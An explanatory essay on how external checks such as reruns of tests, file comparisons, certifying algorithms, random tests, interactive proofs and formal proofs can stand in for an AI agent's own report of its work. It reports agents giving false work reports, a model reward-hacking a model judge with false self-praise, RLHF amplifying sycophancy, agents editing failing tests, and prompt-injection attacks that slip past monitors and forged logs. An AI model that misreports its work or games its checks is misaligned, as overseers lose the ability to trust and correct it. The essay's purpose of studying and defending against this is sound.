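# When External Checks Can Replace an AI Agent's Own Report

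## Claims, records and checks

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. It runs commands, edits files or searches the web, reads the result of each step and picks the next one, sometimes over hundreds of steps. The model only produces text, so a program around it, which developers call the harness or scaffold, turns some of that text into actions and feeds back the results. The agent's report is the message it writes to its user at the end about what it did and whether it worked.

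People rely heavily on these reports. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) describe how a developer typically hands over a task, steps away, comes back to a message, perhaps glances at the changed code, and moves on. In older kinds of automation, such as autopilots, an engineer designed the display that showed the operator what the machine was doing, whereas an agent writes its own summary. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that more than a third of the reports they sampled were wrong.

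The kind of claim an agent makes partly determines whether a check that does not depend on the agent's honesty or judgement can replace its report, because a fixed rule can settle some claims but not others. Who or what does the checking also matters. Asking a second AI model is easy, but it may miss exactly what the first one missed.

### Report, record and state

While the agent works, the harness keeps a record of every tool call and its result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that "the agent does not compose it", so a user can check the agent's report against it. If the agent reports running a test but the record contains no such command, the report is an overclaim, meaning that it asserts work the record contradicts.

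Only the part of the record that the harness writes is independent of the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "transcript" for a record that includes the model's own messages and reasoning as well as the tool calls. Even in the part the harness writes, the agent chooses which commands to run, so the harness will log "42 passed" whether a real test program printed it or the agent ran a one-line script that prints those words.

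The record is only a history of actions. The user usually cares about the state of the world afterwards, meaning which files, database entries and accounts exist and what they contain. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but the customer has a seat only if a reservation exists in the database.

In a real case from Yang and colleagues, an agent's claim matched the record of its edits but failed a check of the result. A user complained that a program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to set up the tables and reported that this ensured they would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its set-up routine discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. The edit was real, so comparing the report with the list of edits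 would have revealed no problem, and only the state of the restarted server showed that the claim was false.

A report's accuracy is also separate from the task's success. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can accurately describe work it failed to finish, or give a false account of work that succeeded.

### One report, four claims

Suppose a bug in a small web shop lets customers log in without entering a password, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent reports, "I fixed the login bug, all 42 tests pass, nothing else changed, and I chose the safest fix." The agent makes all four claims with equal confidence, but they require quite different evidence.

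The easiest claim to check is "all 42 tests pass". A test is a small program that runs a piece of the shop's code and compares the result with an expected one. Anyone can rerun the tests, so nobody has to rely on the agent's word. The rerun has to use the finished code, since the agent may have edited it after running the tests. It also has to use the original tests, since an agent can rewrite or delete a failing one. The total of 42 is reassuring only if the checker knows how many tests there were before the agent's changes.

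Even then, the result is limited. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, an article on programs that justify their own output, repeats the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. The problem is worse in the web shop if all 42 tests also passed while the fault was present. In that case, no test covers empty passwords, and a pass today is no evidence that the repair worked.

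"Nothing else changed" is harder to check than it looks, because it covers more than the files. Version-control software can compare every file before and after the job and list each line that differs. If only the login code differs, the claim holds for the files. But the claim also covers the customer database, the server's settings, and any emails sent while the agent was trying the login form. To confirm it, the owner needs a before-and-after comparison of each place the agent might have changed, or some assurance that the agent could not change it. The owner also needs to know that the list of places is complete, which is the hardest part.

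If an agent reports "I fixed the login bug", the owner can try an empty password again and see that it is refused. But a repair that refuses every password would also pass this test. Whether the bug is fixed depends on what counts as correct login: the right password opens the account, anything else does not, a locked account stays locked, and so on. A precise statement of what an output must satisfy to pass a check is called a specification.

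Anthropic gives a very similar repair as an example. The checks include tests that the system refuses both an empty and a missing password, an inspection of the security log for a blocked attempt, automatic code scans, and a check of whether the agent opened the login files and ran the tests. An AI model, called a model judge, also rates the quality of the code. Anthropic says that in practice most evaluations of coding agents use only tests and a model judge.

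The remaining claim, "I chose the safest fix", depends on which other fixes are considered, what kind of attacker is assumed, and how much inconvenience to customers is acceptable. The owner can check parts of it, such as whether the fix adds outside software or whether a scanner finds any known weakness in it. The record may show whether the agent ever tried an alternative. Two competent engineers could still disagree about whether the fix was the safest, and no rerun or file comparison will settle that disagreement.

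### Meeting a specification and having the right one

The word "fixed" combines two questions that software engineers have long kept separate. Teaching slides from UC Irvine, which draw on a 1984 paper by the engineer Barry Boehm, phrase them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The first, usually called verification, compares the work with the specification. The second, validation, checks whether the specification describes what people wanted. NASA's software handbook also counts checking that there are no unintended features as part of validation.

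*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reading keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A program can fully satisfy a specification based on one reading and still be wrong if the user meant the other, and no tool can tell which one the user meant. Lahiri concludes that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct.

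A specification can also be correct but require too little. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the answer to contain only elements found in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Similarly, if the specification for the login repair never mentions the password-reset page, a fix that opens a security hole there will pass.

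### How training produces systematic errors

An agent's mistakes follow patterns that come from how developers train its model. They first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that this stage produces falsehoods even when the text contains no errors. A model can learn spelling because it has patterns, but birthdays have none, so a model that met a birthday once, or never, can only produce something plausible. In a simplified setting, they show that the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, while it will rarely get a capital city wrong. Two developers who train on much the same text will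 therefore probably produce models with similar weaknesses.

Test scoring also encourages confident answers. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who select models by these scores end up selecting for guessing.

After the first stage, developers commonly show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward function that predicts the choices. They then adjust the model towards answers with high reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when the raters have a bias, such as a liking for answers that agree with them. In the idealised case each answer's new probability is proportional to

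old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. Take a model that endorses a user's false belief half the time, and suppose the raters' bias makes agreement worth one extra point of reward. At β = 1 the model now agrees 73% of the time, and at β = 2 it agrees 88% of the time. The training has amplified a small taste in the raters into a strong habit in the model. A model that almost never agreed with the false belief to begin with would barely move, because there would be little to amplify. Where different developers' raters share a taste, their models can drift in the same direction.

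Developers also train models with an automatic grader in place of the raters. The model gets steady practice at producing whatever the grader scores highly, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that tracking the grader is natural for it to learn. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report a blatant case in *OPD Before RL*. They trained small models on science questions while a model judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. When one question asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the trained model left the derivation out but claimed that it had presented it, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that the response met the criteria. The judge gave this response full marks.

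This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In effect, the model learned to write false reports on its own work, and late in training about three quarters of its answers contained such self-praise. When Wang and colleagues told the same judge to give no credit for it, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The score of a model they had prepared differently before the same kind of training hardly fell, so the outcome is avoidable.

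Unlike an AI agent, a file-comparison program was not trained on the web or rewarded for sounding successful, and it gives the same list for the same two files every time. It may have bugs, but they come from its author, which may itself be a model. A test suite written by the same process as the code inherits that process's assumptions, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), and so confirms that the program does what the model expected. If the agent wrote ten of the web shop's 42 tests this afternoon, an owner who reruns those ten is still checking the login against the agent's idea of how it should work.

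### Who or what can check

An external check is any test of an agent's claim that does not rely on the agent's word. Checkers differ in how much they have in common with the agent.

The checker closest to the agent is the same model, which the user can ask to check the work again in the same conversation or in a fresh session that contains only the finished work. Next comes a larger or smaller model from the same family, and then a model from another developer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call these arrangements self-verification, intra-family and cross-family verification. They count a model before and after its later training as two families, so "cross-family" in their work need not mean two companies.

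Using a different model is one way to make a reviewer more independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, lists three others: hiding the conversation that produced the work from the reviewer, giving it no memory of earlier rounds of review, and keeping it out of a subordinate role that invites deference. Song also warns that models from different developers may still have similar training data and make similar mistakes.

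A mechanical check, such as rerunning tests or comparing files, uses fixed rules or ordinary software and no trained model. Anthropic rates such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle, because they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Model judges can handle free-form answers, but their verdicts vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate them against human judgments.

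Human judgment is the traditional standard, but it is slow and expensive. It is also not fully independent of training, because models can learn to win people's approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment in which training on human feedback made a model's wrong programs more convincing, so evaluators' approval rose by 14.3% although the programs barely improved.

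### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can pass something wrong, which is a false acceptance, or reject something right, which is a false rejection. The login trial makes a false acceptance when it passes a repair that refuses every password. Anthropic cites an example of false rejection from Terminal-Bench, a set of agent tasks. A task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place, so an agent could do the job properly and still fail.

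Anthropic also describes a case that is harder to classify. A model "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result. Anthropic counts this as a shortcoming of the test, but an airline might not, so it again matters whose specification the test was checking.

Each kind of failure has a rate:

- false acceptance rate = the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts
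- false rejection rate = the share of right outputs that the check rejects

A checker's false acceptance rate and false rejection rate mean little separately, since a checker that accepts everything never falsely rejects anything. Even with both rates, a user can't work out how far to trust a pass without knowing how often the agent is right. Say a checker accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 5% of right ones. If the agent gets 80 jobs in 100 right, the checker passes 76 good jobs and 4 bad ones, so about one pass in twenty is wrong. If the agent gets only 40 right, the same checker passes 38 good jobs and 12 bad ones, so nearly one pass in four is wrong.

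This arithmetic assumes that the 20% applies to this agent's mistakes. But that figure comes from some collection of wrong outputs, and this agent's mistakes may be the kind the checker tends to approve. Suppose the agent writes code that rejects an empty password but doesn't handle a request with no password field. A second model trained on the same programming tutorials may miss the same case and approve the code. This is a shared error, a mistake that producer and checker both make on the same case more often than chance predicts. Adding a third reviewer with the same gap would not make the code any safer, because it would approve the code too.

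## What a simple program can check, and what no program can

A second model may share the agent's blind spots, so a safer checker would be a short program that people can fully understand, though such a program usually can't do the agent's job. Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied how a weak but trustworthy checker can still catch the mistakes of a powerful, untrusted producer. The guarantees are the same whether the producer is buggy software, a stranger's computer or an AI model.

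### Checking one answer at a time

Proving a large program correct is very hard, and testing covers only some inputs. But a user who has just run a program on one input only needs that one answer to be right. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, built a theory on this observation, and a journal version followed in 1995. Let f be the function the user wants, P a program that is supposed to compute it, and x the input. A program checker for f is a fast program that may use random numbers and may run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions:

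- if P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with high probability
- if P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects it with high probability

If P is right on x but wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either.

One of their checkers tests P's answer on whether two networks of dots and links are the same apart from the names of the dots. It needs no method of its own for comparing networks. Suppose P's answer is that the two differ. The checker secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles the names of its dots, and runs P on the result and the first network. If the two networks differ, a correct P will output "same" exactly when the checker picked the first. If they are actually the same, the shuffled network gives no clue about which one was picked, so P's output fits the pick only half the time. After twenty rounds, a wrong P has about one chance in a million of passing.

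Blum and Kannan mainly checked programs as they found them. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, ask the producer to do more. A certifying algorithm returns an answer y together with a witness w, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm the answer. The checker has to satisfy the witness property:

if the checker accepts (x, y, w), then y is a correct answer for x.

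The property holds however the producer came up with w, even if the producer guessed or meant to deceive. A rejection is less informative, since the answer may be right even when the witness is bad. McConnell and colleagues also require that the witness be easy to check and that the user can easily understand why it proves the answer.

Two of them, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, came to this view through a bug. From 1991 their software library LEDA included a routine for deciding whether a network is planar, meaning that someone could draw it on paper without any links crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a network that the routine had declared non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The routine supplied a drawing with each "yes" but gave no evidence for a "no". Users had believed the "no" partly because the published algorithm was known to be correct, but the mistake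 was in the programming.

The repaired routine backs up a "no" by pointing to one of two small patterns inside the network. The user only has to understand why nobody can draw either pattern without crossings, and the proof is a few lines long. A much harder theorem, which the user can ignore, shows that every non-planar network contains one of these patterns, so the routine can always find one.

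The greatest common divisor of two numbers is an even simpler case. Suppose an untrusted program returns 18 for the numbers 252 and 198, with the witness (4, −5). The checker confirms three lines of arithmetic:

252 = 14 × 18

198 = 11 × 18

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18

The first two lines show that 18 divides both numbers. The third shows that nothing larger does, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18. A wrong answer fails at least one of these checks. The number 9 divides both, but it has no equation like the one in the third line, since every whole-number combination of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The number 36 has such an equation, 8 × 252 − 10 × 198, but 36 doesn't divide 198.

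Some witnesses prove less than they seem to. McConnell and colleagues give the example of binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it. To show that 50 is missing, the program can return two neighbouring entries, 47 and 53. These prove that 50 is missing only if the list is sorted, and confirming that would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is designed to avoid. The checker has therefore established only that either 50 is missing or the list was out of order. An owner faces much the same problem when an agent reports that a customer isn't in a database and its evidence is an index that may be out of date.

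### Freivalds' random test

A program can check some answers without being given any extra evidence. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a product without repeating that work. Given A, B and a claimed product C, the checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two always agree. The checker works out Br first, so it only ever multiplies a matrix by a single column, which takes n² multiplications each time.

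Take A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]. The true product is [[19, 22], [43, 50]], but the producer returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. With r = (0, 1), the checker gets Br = (6, 8) and then A(Br) = (22, 50), while Cr = (22, 51). The mismatch exposes the error. With r = (1, 0), only the first column of C counts, and that column is correct, so the false answer passes. There are four possible choices of r:

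| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accepts |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accepts |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | rejects |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | rejects |

Half of them catch the error, and at least half will for matrices of any size. If C is wrong, then AB − C has a non-zero entry d in some column j. Multiplying that entry's row by r gives d × rⱼ plus a contribution from the other positions. If the other positions of r stay fixed, switching rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the result by d. The result therefore can't be zero both times, and at least one of the two choices exposes the error. The chance of a false acceptance is thus at most 1/2 per trial, and at most (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, after 20 independent trials.

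Each trial takes about 3n² steps. In the small example, checking takes more work than recomputing the product, since one trial needs 12 multiplications and recomputing needs 8. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 trials take about 6 billion steps, while the usual multiplication takes a trillion. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap.

This error bound is much stronger than a false acceptance rate measured on a sample of wrong answers, because it holds for every wrong C, including one deliberately designed to pass. But it holds only if the producer can't predict r. If the producer knew the checker would use (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. An agent that can read the tests before it writes the code has this kind of advance knowledge.

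### Keeping the trusted part small

An agent's output is often a program, and its user wants to know how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way for a computer to safely run code from a stranger. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The stranger sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's software works out from the program which logical statement must be true for it to obey the policy, then checks step by step that the proof establishes that statement. If the proof passes, the program can run at full speed without monitoring.

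If someone alters the program in transit, the owner's software will normally derive a different statement from it, and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy, so accepting it does no harm.

The stranger does the hard work of finding the proof, and the owner only checks it. The owner has to trust the policy, the software that derives the statement, the proof checker, and the machine they run on, but not the stranger or whatever tool wrote the program and found the proof. An AI model could therefore take the stranger's place without changing the scheme. Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same principle to mathematics.

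All of this depends on the checker being correct, and a large, complicated checker has bugs like any other such program. Theorists have disagreed about when correctness can be assumed. According to McConnell and colleagues, Blum and Kannan allowed a checker to be any reasonably fast program, however complicated, and assumed that it was correct. McConnell and colleagues think this assumption is safe only for the simplest programs. They also point out that the owner of a small checker may be able to prove it correct, or write it in a slower language whose meaning is completely defined, which aren't options for a big producer.

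### Letting the checker ask questions

A witness is a single message. In an interactive proof the checker, called the verifier, can question the producer, called the prover, over several rounds. The verifier has to be fast, and the system needs two properties:

- completeness: an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim
- soundness: no prover, however powerful or devious, can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above some small number s

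The coin-tossing game with the two networks is an interactive proof that they differ. In the MIT lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026) explains that any question a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took, has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. ("Reasonable" here means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.) However, the prover may need an astronomical amount of computing. Later "doubly efficient" proofs keep the prover's work practical too, but they cover a smaller range of problems.

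Two provers help even more, because the verifier can question them separately and compare their answers, as police do with suspects. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that, as a consequence, anyone can rewrite a long proof in a somewhat longer form that a verifier can check by reading only a tiny random part of it.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained AI models to act as the prover. In their opening example, a student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The student knows that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that average doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct. A verifier with a soundness guarantee gives assurance about each answer, because it accepts a wrong one with probability at most s. The guarantee also limits how often the model can be wrong overall. If the verifier accepts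 a share β of the model's answers, then at least a share β − s of all its answers are correct.

Their experiment used the greatest common divisor. They trained a very small model (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and the verifier was the three-line check above, for which s is zero. A model trained only to give answers got 99.8% right. When they trained it on complete proofs as well, it got 98.8% right but proved only 60.3%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only accepted proofs raised the proved share to 78.3%, but very slowly. The best result, 98.6% right and 96.0% proved, came from also showing the model some intermediate steps of the calculation during training.

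Even the best model gave correct answers without a valid proof in about 2.6% of cases. A user who insists on proof has to discard those answers, but will never accept a wrong one. A ten-line program computes the same divisors and witnesses perfectly, so the experiment is useful only as a demonstration. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a separately trained model for each skill.

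The experiment is also relevant to reward hacking. A verifier with s = 0 would not reward the self-praise that Wang and colleagues' models learned, because only a correct answer with a valid proof earns the reward. This holds however deceptive the prover becomes through training, because soundness covers every possible prover.

All these results assume that someone can write the task down as a computation. Much of what people want from AI depends on human judgment, or on looking things up on the web. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat such a source as an "oracle", which the verifier can consult but can't look inside, and try to have the verifier consult it only a few times. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can keep the number of consultations small for every computation. Suppose a task involves a million human judgments and the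 result changes if any one of them does. A dishonest prover could falsify any single judgment, so the verifier would have to repeat them all.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the task is robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgments change. In their most efficient version, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε judgments, or on the order of a hundred if ε is 1%, however many the task itself involved. This version is secure only against provers with realistic computing power. One of their motivating examples is an AI model that writes a long legal contract, which a human can't practically read in full every time. But a contract that one bad clause can ruin is not robust in their sense. The method seems better suited to rating the contract overall than to guaranteeing every clause.

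### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that can seem to rule out external checks altogether. It concerns what programs do, not how they are written. A program's behaviour here means the output it gives for each input, including the inputs on which it runs forever and gives none. Rice proved that if at least one program's behaviour has a property and at least one program's lacks it, no algorithm can take any program and always finish with the correct answer about whether its behaviour has that property.

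Here is a sketch of the proof for one property, "returns 0 on every input". Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Given any program M, we can build a program Q that runs M, ignores the result, and then returns 0. Q returns 0 on every input if M halts, and never returns if M runs forever. An algorithm that could always decide whether a program returns 0 on every input could therefore decide whether M halts, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for any other property that Rice's theorem covers.

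Some people conclude that nobody can verify what AI models produce, because a model can write any program and correctness is a property of a program's behaviour. Using a model as the judge would not help, because a model is also an algorithm and the theorem applies to it too.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem is about one algorithm that must give the right verdict on every program, given only the program. A user can relax each of these demands. The checker may answer "not shown" when it can't tell, and it may require the producer to supply a proof. Whether an arbitrary program meets a specification is undecidable, but checking a given formal proof that it does is a routine calculation. In a discussion under John Wentworth's essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that if asked to judge a program that might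 or might not halt, he would answer, "I'm just going to send it back."

For a property such as "halts on every input", any sound proof system will fail to prove some programs that do have the property, so this policy will unavoidably reject some correct programs. This is usually a minor problem in practice, because a programmer who knows why a program works can normally write it in a way that makes the reason provable. For example, a program with no loops and no calls to itself obviously halts.

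The theorem also doesn't apply to many useful questions. Some are about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain command. Others are about what a program does in a limited time, such as whether it finishes within a million steps, which anyone can check by running it for that long.

### Why "there is none" is harder to prove

You can often prove briefly that something exists by showing it. For example, an input that makes a program fail proves that the program has a bug. It is less obvious what you could show to prove that a program has no bugs.

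A problem about right-angled triangles shows how large the difference can be. The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The witness is the list of colours, which fits in less than a kilobyte, and a short program can check it almost at once. No such colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved this by computer in 2016, and their proof filled about 200 terabytes.

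In complexity theory, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a fast program can check. The class co-NP consists of the questions for which every "no" has such a witness. Most theorists believe the two classes differ. If they do, then for some kinds of problem, no system of proof has a short witness for every true claim of "there is none".

Still, quite a few such claims have a short witness. One equation can prove that no common divisor is larger than 18, even though the claim covers infinitely many numbers. To prove that a network can't be drawn without crossings, it's enough to point out one small pattern in it, which rules out every possible drawing. In both cases, a theorem lets the producer prove that one thing doesn't exist by showing another that does. For the two networks that don't match, no short witness is known that works in every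 case, but the coin-tossing game still lets a prover convince a verifier. When there are few enough places to look, a program can check them all, as in the comparison of the web shop's files.

To settle a claim such as "the repair opens no new security hole", the owner would need a formal proof based on a precise description of what attackers can do, because looking everywhere would not be enough.

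### Is checking easier than producing?

A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, considers this kind of gap one of the most important ideas in AI now that reinforcement learning works well. If checking work is generally easier than producing it, people could hand over work they couldn't do themselves and still know whether it was good.

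Wentworth argues that the belief that checking is easier than producing rests on a biased sample. People who hold it are often thinking of problems in NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. These examples show only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. Outside NP, checking can be harder. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts.

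Several people who replied to the essay objected that this compares two different tasks, because the producer can choose one easy program while the checker has to handle any program. One of them suggested a fairer example, numbers that are the product of two primes. Making one is easy because you just multiply two primes, but recognising a large one is very hard because you have to find its factors. The producer, however, already knows the factors. A checker given only 8,633 has to search for them, but has almost nothing to do if the producer supplies "8,633 = 89 × 97". Much of the difficulty in Wentworth's example comes from letting the producer hand over a result without showing why it is correct.

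Another reply argued more formally that checking can never be harder than solving if the problem stays the same and any sound method of proof counts, because the checker can always ignore the producer and solve the problem alone. That is true, but it is little help to someone who delegated the work because they couldn't do it.

Christiano argues mostly from experience. People find it easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that reviewers look good only because nobody expects them to find every error. He said that if missing an error carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

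Wentworth and Christiano disagree most sharply about producers who want to deceive. Wentworth thinks deception makes checking much harder, because the checker has to rule out every possible trick while the producer needs only one that works. Christiano agrees that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security hole, but says that a claim to have found one is usually easy to check, and that the finder can settle a dispute by carrying out the attack. Other AI systems could therefore search for holes. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking but malicious code, and reported that lay people could quickly recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

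This plan is weakest when the search finds nothing. One participant asked how a process that only points out flaws could show that none are left. The process is very useful because it replaces a claim that no flaws exist with a series of claims that specific flaws do, but concluding that none are left still depends on how good the searchers are. If they share a blind spot with the producer, their failure to find flaws is little evidence that there are none. Wentworth added that a shortage of known examples of undetectable flaws is weak evidence that they are rare, since people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and seeing how the numbers fall off.

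In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth predicts that close research into almost any keyboard, carpet or fridge in the house would turn up flaws that make life worse and that were worth paying to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. This is weaker evidence against Christiano than it looks, because Christiano claims that finding flaws is easier than designing something better, and a buyer who can't spot what is wrong with a fridge would have far more trouble designing a better one.

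Wentworth's argument is stronger as evidence about delegation. To rely on an agent's work, users need to be able to check it thoroughly enough with a reasonable amount of effort. Checking can be easier than doing the work and still take too much effort and miss too much. Wentworth gives the example of a contractor who delivers a large piece of code in C, which closely resembles the case of an AI agent. Tools can prove such code correct, but Wentworth argues that specifying precisely what the code should do takes at least as much work as writing it.

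Another commenter on that essay divided hard-to-check work into two kinds. In the first, the reviewer can tell that the work is too hard to follow, and can send it back or ask for a simpler version, as Christiano recommends. In the second, the reviewer is sure the work is fine but has missed a problem. The commenter thought this was rare with a good reviewer, but it is the dangerous case, because nothing prompts the reviewer to send the work back. A program that accepts only complete formal proofs rejects a step that merely looks convincing, as it would any other gap.

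## From a passed check to a fact about the world

Even a complete formal proof is only about symbols. Someone has to decide whether those symbols match a real program, running on a real computer, for its owner's purpose. Computer scientists and philosophers argued about that decision decades before AI models wrote code.

### The dispute over program verification

In the 1970s some computer scientists hoped that programmers would prove their programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians don't trust a theorem just because somebody has published a proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found a fatal flaw in it. Confidence builds slowly, as people read a proof, explain it to each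 other, rework it and use the result. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof of correctness, and predicted that nobody would read the proof.

Small proof checkers have largely answered this objection, since people can read the checker instead of the proof.

De Millo and colleagues' other objections have held up better. One is that no proof can show that a formal specification captures what someone informally wanted. They also argued that proving a program meets its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In practice, programmers revise the program with the specification in mind, and revise the specification after seeing how the program fails. When an agent writes both the code and the specification, the two are not independent from the start.

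In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is an abstract procedure, so a proof can settle what it does. But a program in a computer's memory is a physical cause of physical events, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

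The logician Jon Barwise pointed out in 1989 that this gap runs through all applied mathematics. As Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, explains, a theorem about a mathematical model carries over to the world only to the extent that the model fits. The result is conditional:

if the model fits the machine, the program does on the machine what the proof establishes for the model.

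The "if" can't be proved, so it needs evidence. But Barwise thought computers were a favourable case, because people built them and understand fairly well how they work.

Defenders of verification also denied that they had ever promised certainty. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that published Fetzer's article, accused the article of misrepresenting the field's goals on this point. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gave a shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. For a specification that every program satisfies, a one-step proof shows that a real program on real hardware satisfies it, although such a proof has no practical use.

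The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who believe that proof makes testing unnecessary. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he reports asking a colleague what was left to test in seL4, an operating system core whose functions all have formal proofs. The developers still test code that is assumed correct in the proof, configurations the proof doesn't cover, speed, and how seL4 works with other software. They also test whether its functions do what people intended.

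Barwise was more worried about users and surroundings than about hardware. Many faults in released software arise because the designers failed to anticipate some situation or use. A proof that the web shop's login opens only for the right password doesn't show who is typing it.

### Seven kinds of claim

What a passed check establishes therefore depends on what else has to be true. For an agent's claims, this varies a great deal:

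| Kind of claim | Example from the web shop | What a passed check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal fact | "This function rejects an empty password" | Whether the formal version matches the code on the server |
| Fact in a trusted log | "I ran the tests after my last edit" | Whether anyone but the harness can write to the log |
| Reading from a sensor or database | "Order 318 is paid" | Whether the agent could have changed the reading |
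| Something never happened | "I emailed no customers" | Whether the log covers every way of sending email |
| Meaning or relevance | "The manual supports this fix" | Whether the passage means what the agent takes it to mean |
| The agent's reasons | "I deleted the file because nothing used it" | Whether that reason led to the deletion |
| Forecast or judgement of quality | "The site will cope with holiday traffic" | What will happen, or whose standards apply |

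A log is good evidence only if nobody can forge its entries. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a security gate that lets an agent act only if the platform's records allow it. In tests, the gate blocked every unauthorised action when the records were intact, but 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of the confirmation records were forged. Even a genuine confirmation shows only that the user approved the action, not that the action worked or was a good idea.

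Checks that read a database have a similar weakness. An agent that can edit the shop's orders can mark order 318 as paid when no money has arrived. The bank's record is better evidence because the agent can't edit it.

As with "nothing else changed", the owner can trust the agent's claim "I emailed no customers" only if the log covers every way of sending email. It may be simpler to give the agent no access to the mail server. Yin tested a monitor that searched a model's output for signs that the model had followed malicious instructions hidden in its input. When the model followed them without leaving a trace in its output, the monitor caught only 60% of cases.

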